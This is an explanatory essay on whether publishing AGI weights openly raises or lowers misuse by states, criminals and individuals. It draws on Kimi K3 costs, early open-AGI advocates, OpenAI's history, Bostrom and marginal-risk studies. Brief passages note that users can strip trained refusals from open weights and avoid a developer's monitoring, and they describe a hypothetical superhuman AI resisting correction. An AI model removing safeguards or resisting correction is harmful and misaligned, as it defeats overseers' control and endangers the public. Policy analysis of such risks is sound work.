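# Whether publishing AGI openly raises or lowers the risk of misuse by states and others

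## What would be released, and who could misuse it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A developer could release an AGI openly by publishing everything others need to run it, with no control over who does. Or the developer could keep the system on computers it controls and decide who can use it and on what terms. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about which choice leaves more room for misuse, meaning deliberate use by people to cause serious harm. Accidents and systems that act against their own users raise different problems.

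No developer has released an AGI, so people can only infer conclusions about AGI from recent AI models, some of which anyone can download.

### Code, weights, data and computing power

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a large language model, on 16 July 2026 and put it up for download eleven days later. Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and still trailed the strongest closed models overall.

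Four things go into such a model. Source code is the human-readable programs that train and run it. Training data is the text, images and other material it learns from. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, they let a model turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Computing power is the chips, memory and electricity needed to train the model and to run it each time someone uses it.

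A working copy needs only some of these components. Someone with the weights, a program to run them and enough chips has all of the model's abilities, even without the training data. Someone with only the code has an untrained network, and training it takes the data and far more computing power than running it does. The program that runs the weights is easy to get and use. vLLM is free and runs many different models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command that starts K3 on a suitable server. Training data matters more to people who want to check or rebuild a model. CSET notes that the data can help explain a model's outputs, and that replicating a model typically takes nearly all of its components.

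The founders of early AGI projects spoke of "source code" because they largely expected a system's intelligence to come from its programmed design. Bill Hibbard's and Ben Goertzel's proposals for open AGI date from that period. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) still listed the technical information about an AI system as papers, data and source code, and did not mention weights. She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, because it is hard to reconstruct a system from them. She considered releasing all of an AGI's code extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down. For a system that learns its abilities, that warning now applies to the weights. As a compromise, she suggested publishing the code that states the system's objective and withholding the code that pursues it. The nearest equivalent today is to publish the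 training code and withhold the weights.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for several arrangements, which differ in what the developer can still do once other people are using the system.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing, perhaps not even the news that the system exists | All use, since only insiders have access | Everything | Everything |
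| Restricted access | Use of the system by chosen partners | Partners' use, as far as the contract allows | The model and its safeguards | Any partner's access |
| Hosted service | Use of the system by customers, over the internet | Accounts, requests and answers | The model and its safeguards | Accounts or the whole service, but not answers already given |
| Published research | Ideas, methods and results | Its own system, not what others build | Its own system | Nothing that it has published |
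| Code only | Programs without the learned weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Future versions | No copy that someone has already made |
| Open weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Nothing on other people's machines | Future versions | No copy that someone has already made |
| Full open source | The model, its code and enough about its training to study and change it | Nothing on other people's machines | Future versions | No copy, nor the knowledge of how to build a successor |

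These arrangements can overlap. A company may publish its research but offer the model only as a hosted service. Secrecy, restricted access and hosting all count as closed, because the weights stay with the developer or with hosts it has chosen. Customers of a hosted model can still copy some of its abilities without access to its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Researchers call this distillation.

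The developer of a hosted model can use safeguards to stop harmful use, including refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. After Anthropic found that people had used its closed model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can't do this for a model that runs on a stranger's computer, because the filters, monitoring and bans operate on the developer's own servers. The trained refusals are part of the released weights, but users can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

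That judgement fits refusals and filters better than it fits abilities the model never acquired, which a user would have to teach it. Moonshot tried this approach with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 launched in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training before it published the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and K3 33.3%. If those unaudited figures are right, the cuts removed only a small part of the gain in hacking ability. Any further cuts would not reach every copy, because Moonshot published the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, and cannot replace the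 copies on other people's machines with a safer version.

A model's licence still applies after its weights are published. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in the licence for K3.1 Pro. A company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Terms like these bind businesses that Moonshot could sue, but a fraud ring would ignore them.

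K3 is an open-weight model, though news reports often call it "open-source". Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that the company has not published all the data it trained K3 on, or full details of how it did the training. The difference hardly matters for most misuse, since a person who wants to run the model and remove its refusals needs only the weights. The unreleased data and training details would matter more to a state that wanted to learn how to build its own model.

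### What a free download costs to run

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, as measured by Hyperstack, a company that rents out servers. Runpod, another rental company, says it is larger because Moonshot stored most of the model at 4 bits but kept some parts at 16, and because the compressed parts need extra scaling numbers.

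All of this has to sit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic. Nearly every layer of K3 contains 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists 104 billion parameters as active for each token. Using only part of the model at a time saves a great deal of arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts.

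NVIDIA's B300, a current accelerator, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold K3's 1,561 gigabytes of weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and sellers package the chips in servers of eight. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes by the sellers' count, though NVIDIA's datasheet gives 2.1 terabytes, and vLLM's engineers write that K3 "can barely fit" in one such server. Eight of the older B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 gigabytes too few for the weights, so K3 needs sixteen of them. NVIDIA's guide *Kimi-K3* sets up one copy of the model on 32 H200s, which are older still.

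In late 2025 the hardware seller Exxact offered a server with eight B300s from $435,633, though prices may have changed since. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimated that an H200 system to run Kimi K3 would cost 100 to 200 million yen, and judged this unrealistic for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes.

People who can't afford to buy this hardware can rent it. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,730 for a full day and $3,450 for a weekend. Downloading and starting the model takes roughly an hour. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* listing starts at $40,228 a month. One person with savings can therefore run a private copy of K3 for a few days, and a criminal business with steady income can keep one running all year.

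Runpod's tested single-server set-up handles only 16 long conversations at a time, though. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* page. Sixty-four accelerators means eight servers, which would cost about $3.5 million at Exxact's price. Ordinary users are better off with Moonshot's hosted version, which SemiAnalysis lists at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The extra money lets a misuser avoid Moonshot's supervision. The rental company still knows who is paying, so some oversight could survive an open release if the law or the company's own rules used that information.

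The barrier is also lower for smaller models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters that, according to its makers, ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agentic tests at its release. The paper calls the whole model family open source.

 At 4 bits each, its weights would take about 188 gigabytes, which fits on a single B300 with room to spare.

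Nobody knows how large an AGI would be. If it needed a hundred times K3's hardware, renting that hardware at today's rate would cost about $7,200 an hour, which would shut out nearly all individuals and most gangs but no sizeable state. If it ran on one server, the cost of running it would do very little to prevent misuse.

### Who might misuse it

CSET's account of open models names foreign adversaries and "malicious non-state actors". Those two groups are too broad for this subject, and they leave out a government that turns the technology on its own population. Six kinds of misuser are worth keeping apart, each with an invented but plain example:

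- A leading AI state, such as the United States or China, uses an AGI to find flaws in a rival's power grid and prepares to switch it off.
- A state without a frontier AI industry uses one to do the engineering for a missile programme that its own experts could not complete.
- A government has an AGI read its citizens' private messages and pick out the people who are organising protests.
- An organised criminal group runs thousands of simultaneous conversations with fraud victims, each in the victim's own language.
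- A terrorist group looks for help in making a biological weapon.
- An individual makes fake sexual images of someone they know and uses them for blackmail.

The third overlaps with the first two, since any state can abuse its own people. It needs separate treatment because the state committing the abuse also writes the laws and commands the police.

These actors differ in what they could do without the release. Researchers call the improvement a tool gives someone at a harmful task its uplift, and the risk a release adds beyond the tools already available its marginal risk. A state with its own advanced laboratories might gain little from a published AGI, while one without them might gain a great deal. The actors also differ in money, which matters given the cost of running K3. A closed developer can ban a fraudster's account, but it may be in no position to refuse its own government. Similarly,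 a criminal law that deters a blackmailer may not deter a foreign army. A release could therefore make one kind of abuse easier and another harder, and weighing them requires judging how bad each would be.

A developer has to judge whether releasing an AGI openly would lead to more or less misuse than keeping it under closed control, and who would misuse it. Lawmakers have to decide what kind of rules to write. Act-based rules forbid a harmful act whatever tool the offender used, as laws against fraud do. Tool-based rules limit who may make, publish or hold the tool before anyone has done harm, as a licence requirement for publishing weights would. Answering one question does not settle the other. A person may think a developer would be reckless to publish an AGI and still object to a law against publishing it, for instance because the government enforcing that law would be among those most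 likely to misuse the AGI.

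## Why was open AGI proposed as the safer course?

The first people to propose an open AGI worried mainly about whoever would own a closed one. They knew criminals and terrorists could also download a published system, but thought society could cope with that more easily than with a small group that had an AGI to itself.

### Builders as humanity's agents

At the first conference on AGI, in 2008, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard argued that open AGI was the safer course. People usually pictured AI as a threat to humanity, and in *Open Source AI* he asked them to consider also that it could let a few people take dictatorial control of everyone else.

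Hibbard's argument starts from the division of labour. Specialists often act as agents, making decisions for other people, as when officials write laws for voters or executives run companies for shareholders. An agent can become corrupt, serving his own interests at the expense of the people he represents. The main check on this is transparency, which lets those people see what the agent decides and in what circumstances. Building a superhuman AI would take extreme expertise and large resources, and the result would affect everyone, so Hibbard concluded that its designers and funders would be agents for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not. The law did not treat them that way, and the temptation to cheat would be intense. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents and to require transparency from them, including an open-source design.

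This is a good argument for scrutiny, but a weaker one for letting everybody run the system. Shareholders can read a company's accounts without being allowed to spend its money, and inspectors could likewise examine an AGI without being allowed to copy it. But an inspector is also an agent, and a government could put pressure on one, so someone who accepts Hibbard's reasoning has some reason to want the design published. Publishing the design would still leave the agents' decisions hidden. A police ministry could run a published AGI on its citizens' messages, and nobody outside would learn of it from the code.

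Hibbard also doubted that anyone could design an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to people, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed. He reasoned that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He thought the next best thing was openness, which would let as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Finally, he expected openness to make the politics of AI more cooperative, by letting the public and the experts it trusts take part in the decisions.

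He conceded that publication might let malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs, but argued that benign and competent people must out-compete them and that the AIs of the "good guys" should stop the others. He expected the good side to win. AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, he thought, because liberal democracies led the world in science. Progress up to human level would be gradual, which would give voters time to get used to talking computers and household robots and to start demanding AI that benefits everyone. Years or even decades might then pass before any explosive growth in intelligence, because a mind has to learn by dealing with the world. Democratic governments control more technology than any other institution, so with that much time they would win a race based on an open design.

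That answer relies on governments for defence, though they might misuse AGI themselves. It depends on voters keeping their government honest, so it offers little to people who cannot vote theirs out. It also assumes that defenders will be safe if they have better AIs than attackers. Better AIs might help them wear down a fraud gang over the years, but a single attack with an engineered disease could still do enormous damage.

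Hibbard accepted that humanity has arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he thought these weapons were a poor comparison for AI. They are useful only for killing and harming people. The elites who hold their secrets have reasons not to use them, because doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elites' own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing production. AI can also help its owner prevent others from developing AI, which is much less true of the weapons.

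These differences explain why a secret AGI could be more dangerous in an elite's hands than a secret bomb design, but they don't make it safe to publish an AGI. An AGI could presumably do much of a weapons scientist's work, so releasing it might reveal the weapons details that Hibbard thought were better kept secret.

His evidence came from his own career. In 1989 he created Vis5D, an open-source program for displaying data in three dimensions, and none of the problems he had feared from making it open source occurred. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also a weak guide to the risks of open AGI, because it would be hard to hurt anyone with Vis5D.

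### Elites, reviewers and terrorists

Ben Goertzel had a stake in the question because he had co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness an intuition in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) and did not try to prove it.

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are "genuine saints". They put more trust in large numbers of reviewers, citing Linus's law, a saying among programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They thought a closed project could hardly get as much criticism of its code or its theory.

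Goertzel and Pitt recognized that terrorists might take an open project's code and develop it into something destructive. But they observed that knowledge about many very dangerous technologies is already public, and that the many existing terrorist groups make scant use of it. They attributed this to the fact that people who join such groups have seldom learned to turn published science into working systems.

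A finished AGI could weaken that protection. In 2012, an open project published concepts and tools that a skilled team would still have had to develop. An AGI would have engineering skill of its own, and a user could ask it for help in plain language. Terrorists would still need materials, money and some manual skill, so the protection might hold against plots that depend on laboratory work but fail against those that need only a computer.

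Goertzel and Pitt also listed ways a closed group can lose control of its secret. Someone may subvert its leaders, an outside party may use force, or a member may defect for power, for reward or because of a quarrel. They wrote that history is full of such cases, though they named none. Most of these routes favour states, which have spies, police and soldiers. But a state that steals an AGI has good reason to keep it from everyone else, while publication also gives it to people who could never have stolen it.

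Goertzel and Pitt thought governments could not keep AGI out of circulation by banning the research. They expected that nobody could draw a workable line between AGI research and ordinary useful software before an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes human-level AGI look close to the public and to politicians. After that moment, they thought some countries would continue the research whatever the others agreed. A ban that some countries broke might leave the first AGI to "rogue nations", and a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. If they were right, someone will build AGI despite a ban, but whether the builder should publish it is a separate question.

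They wrote that it was impossible to balance these factors rigorously because doing so involved too many assumptions. They added that nobody really understood how public knowledge of dangerous technology plays out even in the present world, and that neither approach was a complete solution.

### Three groups that might hold an AGI

After Goertzel, Hibbard and other colleagues published an article in favour of transparent AI, readers objected that bad people would get hold of it. In March 2016, Goertzel accepted part of this objection in *Transparent AGI* (Goertzel, 2016), granting that any particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the public. That would depend on how good the group was, how many clever and malevolent people there were, how much the system cost to run, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out.

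He replied that an open project would produce a different AGI from a closed one. A wider range of people would work on it, and no commercial goal would lead them to overlook promising ideas or risks. A small elite team could still copy the public code and perfect its own version. The choice might therefore be between a worse AGI that a closed group owns and a better one that nobody owns.

The strength of the case for openness depends on how AGI comes about. If it takes one simple trick, Goertzel saw a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If AGI is a large combination of parts that takes years to put together, a diverse community has more to contribute. Its secrets would also leak, because employees change companies.

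Goertzel proposed comparing the odds that each of three kinds of group gets hold of an AGI and things go wrong. The first kind is malevolent, the second has broadly beneficial aims, and the third has narrow but not malevolent aims, such as profit or national security. Openness would seem to raise the odds for the first kind. Goertzel suspected that closed development would raise them for the other two, especially the third.

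He suggested that a decision tree might help but gave no numbers, so those in the table below are invented. For each kind of group, the table multiplies the chance that the group's use of AGI is the decisive one by the chance that this use goes wrong.

| Group whose use is decisive | Closed | Open, with a sounder system | Open, with no gain in soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
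| Benevolent | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Narrow aims | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 | 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Total chance of a bad outcome | 0.275 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Openness quadruples the risk from malign groups in both open cases. If it also halves the chance that the AGI goes wrong in benevolent or narrow hands, the total risk still falls, from 27.5% to 24%. If it doesn't reduce that chance, the total rises to 32%. With these figures, openness lowers the total risk only if it improves the system enough to cut that chance by more than about 28%.

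The result also depends on the other guesses. If openness does produce the sounder system but the malign share is 25% instead of 20%, with the other two groups splitting the rest equally, the open total rises to 27.5%, the same as the closed one. A sounder system might also serve malign users better, since they too want a tool that works. With the malign share at 20%, raising their chance of doing harm from 0.8 to 0.95 in the middle column brings the total to 27%, which removes most of the advantage of openness.

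"Going awry" also covers more than misuse. When a benevolent group's AGI goes awry, the cause is usually an accident, and having many reviewers might well prevent some accidents. Reviewers are less likely to stop an owner from deliberately abusing a system that works perfectly. For misuse alone, the case for openness has to rest more on taking the decisive position away from companies and armies. In the column with no gain in soundness, that shift lowers the chance of going awry by 9 percentage points, while the malign groups raise it by 12.

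Recent open-weight models are only a weak test of Goertzel's main claim. The example he had in mind was Linux, which programmers built together. Outsiders can study and adapt Kimi K3, but they did not build it together.

### OpenAI's founding case and Alexander's reply

By then a much richer project, OpenAI, had taken up the idea. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email from Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He wanted the technology to "belong to the world" through a non-profit.

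OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced its announcement, in which OpenAI called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. The post now on the website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely" and reads "as possible". In both versions, OpenAI strongly encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents, but it did not promise to publish everything.

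Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that OpenAI's work would be open source and usable by everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the really bad case was one overwhelmingly powerful AI in Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it. This is close to Hibbard's answer. Both answers work if a defender with an AGI can block an attacker with the same AGI without unacceptable losses, but neither man had evidence for that.

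Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview and attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, things would already have gone better than Alexander expected. He described a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so she will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and give her a long lead. But if she puts her work on the internet before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the timing depends on the most careless person in the world.

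Alexander assumed a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly goes from below human ability to far above it. In his example, an AI has the intelligence of a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun on 1 February. He supported this with evolution, which took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also assumed that such an AI would be hard to control, because programs do what their programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. Google can patch a map program that sends drivers over a cliff, but a superhuman AI might resist being patched.

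Alexander's advice depends on how fast AI improves and whether people can control it. If it improves slowly and people can control it, many roughly equal AIs will exist side by side, and it will matter who controls them. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense in that case. If AI improves very fast and still obeys its user, a malicious user, whom he calls Dr. Evil, is a real danger, and Alexander would not give him the research. This is the only case in which he argued for secrecy because of misuse, and his main argument concerns an AI that nobody controls.

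Much of the disagreement between Hibbard and Alexander is therefore about how fast AI will improve. So far it has improved over years, through many successive models, which is closer to what Hibbard expected. But Hibbard expected any explosive growth to come after human-level AI, so progress so far does not rule it out.

Alexander gave less weight to the danger from powerful owners. He noted that rivals had overtaken Microsoft despite fears of its monopoly, and that a government could break up or regulate a company that abused AI. He also thought that even a world run by Google would be better than extinction. These checks apply to companies, not to the government that enforces them. His example of a state with a monopoly was the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. It bombed two cities but otherwise mostly failed to press its advantage. That is weak evidence of how a government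 would use AGI, because it could turn AGI on its own population without destroying anything it values.

### Bostrom on racing and monopoly

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published as a report in 2016 and in a journal in 2017, distinguished two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem, which includes misuse, is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good.

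Bostrom generally used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Developers who share all this differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front in the last stage of the race. A leader who needs six months to build and test controls may then have to give up first place to someone less careful. The leader would also fall behind with a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom's race resembles Dr. Amoral's, but it can happen without AI leaping ahead within weeks, as long as competitors are close and the prize for coming first is large.

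This argument applies mostly to what developers publish while they are still trying to build an AGI. A developer who publishes a finished AGI has already won the race to build it, though the release may start another race to improve it.

A closer race also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quoted Musk as saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible" to have it. Who gains in practice depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favours those who are already rich or powerful, including governments. If what is missing is a final idea, openness helps small groups, because they can build on everyone else's work.

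Bostrom illustrated the advantage of size with a simple model. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and each arrives at a rate of r per researcher per year. A lone researcher who works for y years finds any given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and finds all of them with probability p^k. A team of n researchers finds each idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), so it is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. With invented values of ry = 0.1 and n = 10, p is about 0.095 and q is about 0.63. The team is then nearly 13,000 times as likely to succeed if both sides must find five ideas, but less than seven times as likely if four of the five are already public.

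The cost of running Kimi K3 suggests that computing power will matter a great deal. If an AGI were as expensive to run, a state could run far more copies of it than a gang or the citizens under state surveillance could, so giving everyone the same weights would not give them the "AI powers" Musk wanted them to have.

The paper's discussion of attack and defence bears most directly on misuse. Suppose a destructive microbe is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. Bostrom expected that in a world with many independent actors, somebody would release it sooner or later, perhaps by accident, for blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to end the world. Adding more good actors doesn't help, because a single bad actor is enough. This is a serious problem for Hibbard's and Altman's answer, but only in fields where attack is much cheaper than defence. Bostrom asked whether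 cyberwarfare or drones might be such fields, but did not claim to know.

He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all start from the same published design, their AIs may share the same flaw. And without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs, any balance between them might not last.

Bostrom judged the different kinds of openness separately:

- **Safety methods:** Sharing them is "unambiguously good", so long as it does not give away too much else.
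- **Goals and governance:** Openness here is generally welcome. It helps projects whose aims many people like, and rivals who expect to share in the success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Capabilities:** The effect is mixed. Society can prepare and supervise, but the race may get worse, and a government can see more easily when to take over a project.
- **Code and science:** Publishing them early probably costs little, since they would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. Publishing them late makes the race closer at the worst moment.

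Weights are not on his list. They most resemble code, and a developer could publish an AGI's weights only at the late stage. Hibbard most wanted the public to see the builders' decisions and circumstances, which are closer to goals and governance. A developer can be open about those and still keep the weights private.

Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, raise the risk to humanity's whole future, though he called all his conclusions tentative. He thought people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to want a close race, since it would probably spread the benefits more widely.

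Bostrom saw a drawback in publishing early with the hope of closing later. If a developer can reverse its policy of openness, the policy does not credibly commit it to sharing an advanced AI, and that commitment is one of the main reasons to want openness.

### OpenAI's retreat

From the beginning, OpenAI had kept the option of not releasing its technology. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

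On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the answer from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument without disputing it and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

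OpenAI made this reservation partly public. It said on an undated page about its mission that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Goertzel warned in a list of open AI projects that OpenAI had no long-term commitment to open development.

Under Sutskever's reading, openness would not provide the defence against Dr. Evil that Altman proposed. A company can share the benefits of an AGI, such as free answers or cheaper medicines, and still decide who may use the system and for what. Altman's defence needed many people to have AIs of comparable power, which sharing the benefits would not give them.

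OpenAI also had a financial reason to change. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that building an AGI would take billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise. In 2016 Goertzel had described OpenAI's backers as already too rich for big companies to buy. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public (2026).

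Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company. OpenAI responded in 2024 by publishing Sutskever's email and stating that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

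## How is the effect of a release on misuse estimated?

Early arguments for and against open AGI rested on little evidence about misuse. Researchers have since developed more careful ways to estimate how a release affects it. Most of these methods start from what people could already do without the release.

### Marginal risk

An open model can give accurate information about germs that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A study that shows only what the model can do therefore says little about what its release added. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to isolate the added part, the marginal risk. It takes one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

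1. Name the threat: who would do what, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
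6. State the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how far running costs will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk from open image models considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But a user could train an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then use the trained version. Many open models also ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them spreading, although platforms could remove the images and the specially trained versions.

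In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on Moonshot's hacking test suggest that the finding is a poor guide to current models.

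They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. By themselves, those studies did not show whether open models had raised the risk or left it unchanged.

The result of the fourth step depends on the baseline. A developer can compare an open model with web search, the open models already available, or the same model offered as a hosted service. OpenAI, for example, tested its open-weight model gpt-oss against existing models before releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a hosted service is safe. Its safeguards sometimes fail, and a thief's request to find flaws in a program looks much the same as a request from the program's owner.

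A developer could use marginal risk to excuse almost any release. Suppose each new open model raises expected harm by 10% over the best one already out. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the harm is 2.6 times what it was at the start, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had already rejected this reasoning in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They thought researchers should disregard how little a paper adds to earlier work, or whether someone else would soon publish the same thing, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

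This objection is stronger for lawmakers than for a single developer. If a rival will publish an equal model next month, a developer that withholds its model prevents about a month of misuse. A law can cover the rival too, so lawmakers should compare the whole series of releases with a world without them.

Scott Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's plan in 2015, is now neutral about open weights, partly because he expects harm to grow in small steps that people will notice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that governments will panic and ban everything after the first deaths. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points. A ban also wouldn't remove the models people had already downloaded, so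 it would have to come before anyone published the really dangerous one.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their method as a complete guide to releasing a model. It includes no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified.

### When publication helps attackers more

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and held back the weights of its larger versions for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics, also drawing on that field, argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

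Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked whether these arguments, borrowed from other fields, apply to AI. Publication gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, so its effect on misuse depends on which side can do more with that knowledge.

An attacker gains little from publication if they would have discovered the same thing alone or learned it from another attacker, and nothing if they cannot apply it. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that range depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps strong teams that had come close to finding it, code helps less capable teams, and weights help those who could not afford the training. If a developer published an AGI's weights, those who gained most would probably include many states without a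 frontier AI industry and any criminal group that could rent the servers to run them.

Publication helps defenders only if it tells them something they did not know, someone looks for a fix, a fix exists, and it reaches everybody who needs it. These conditions often hold for software flaws. Programmers can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Other people could probably have found the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret achieves little.

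Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

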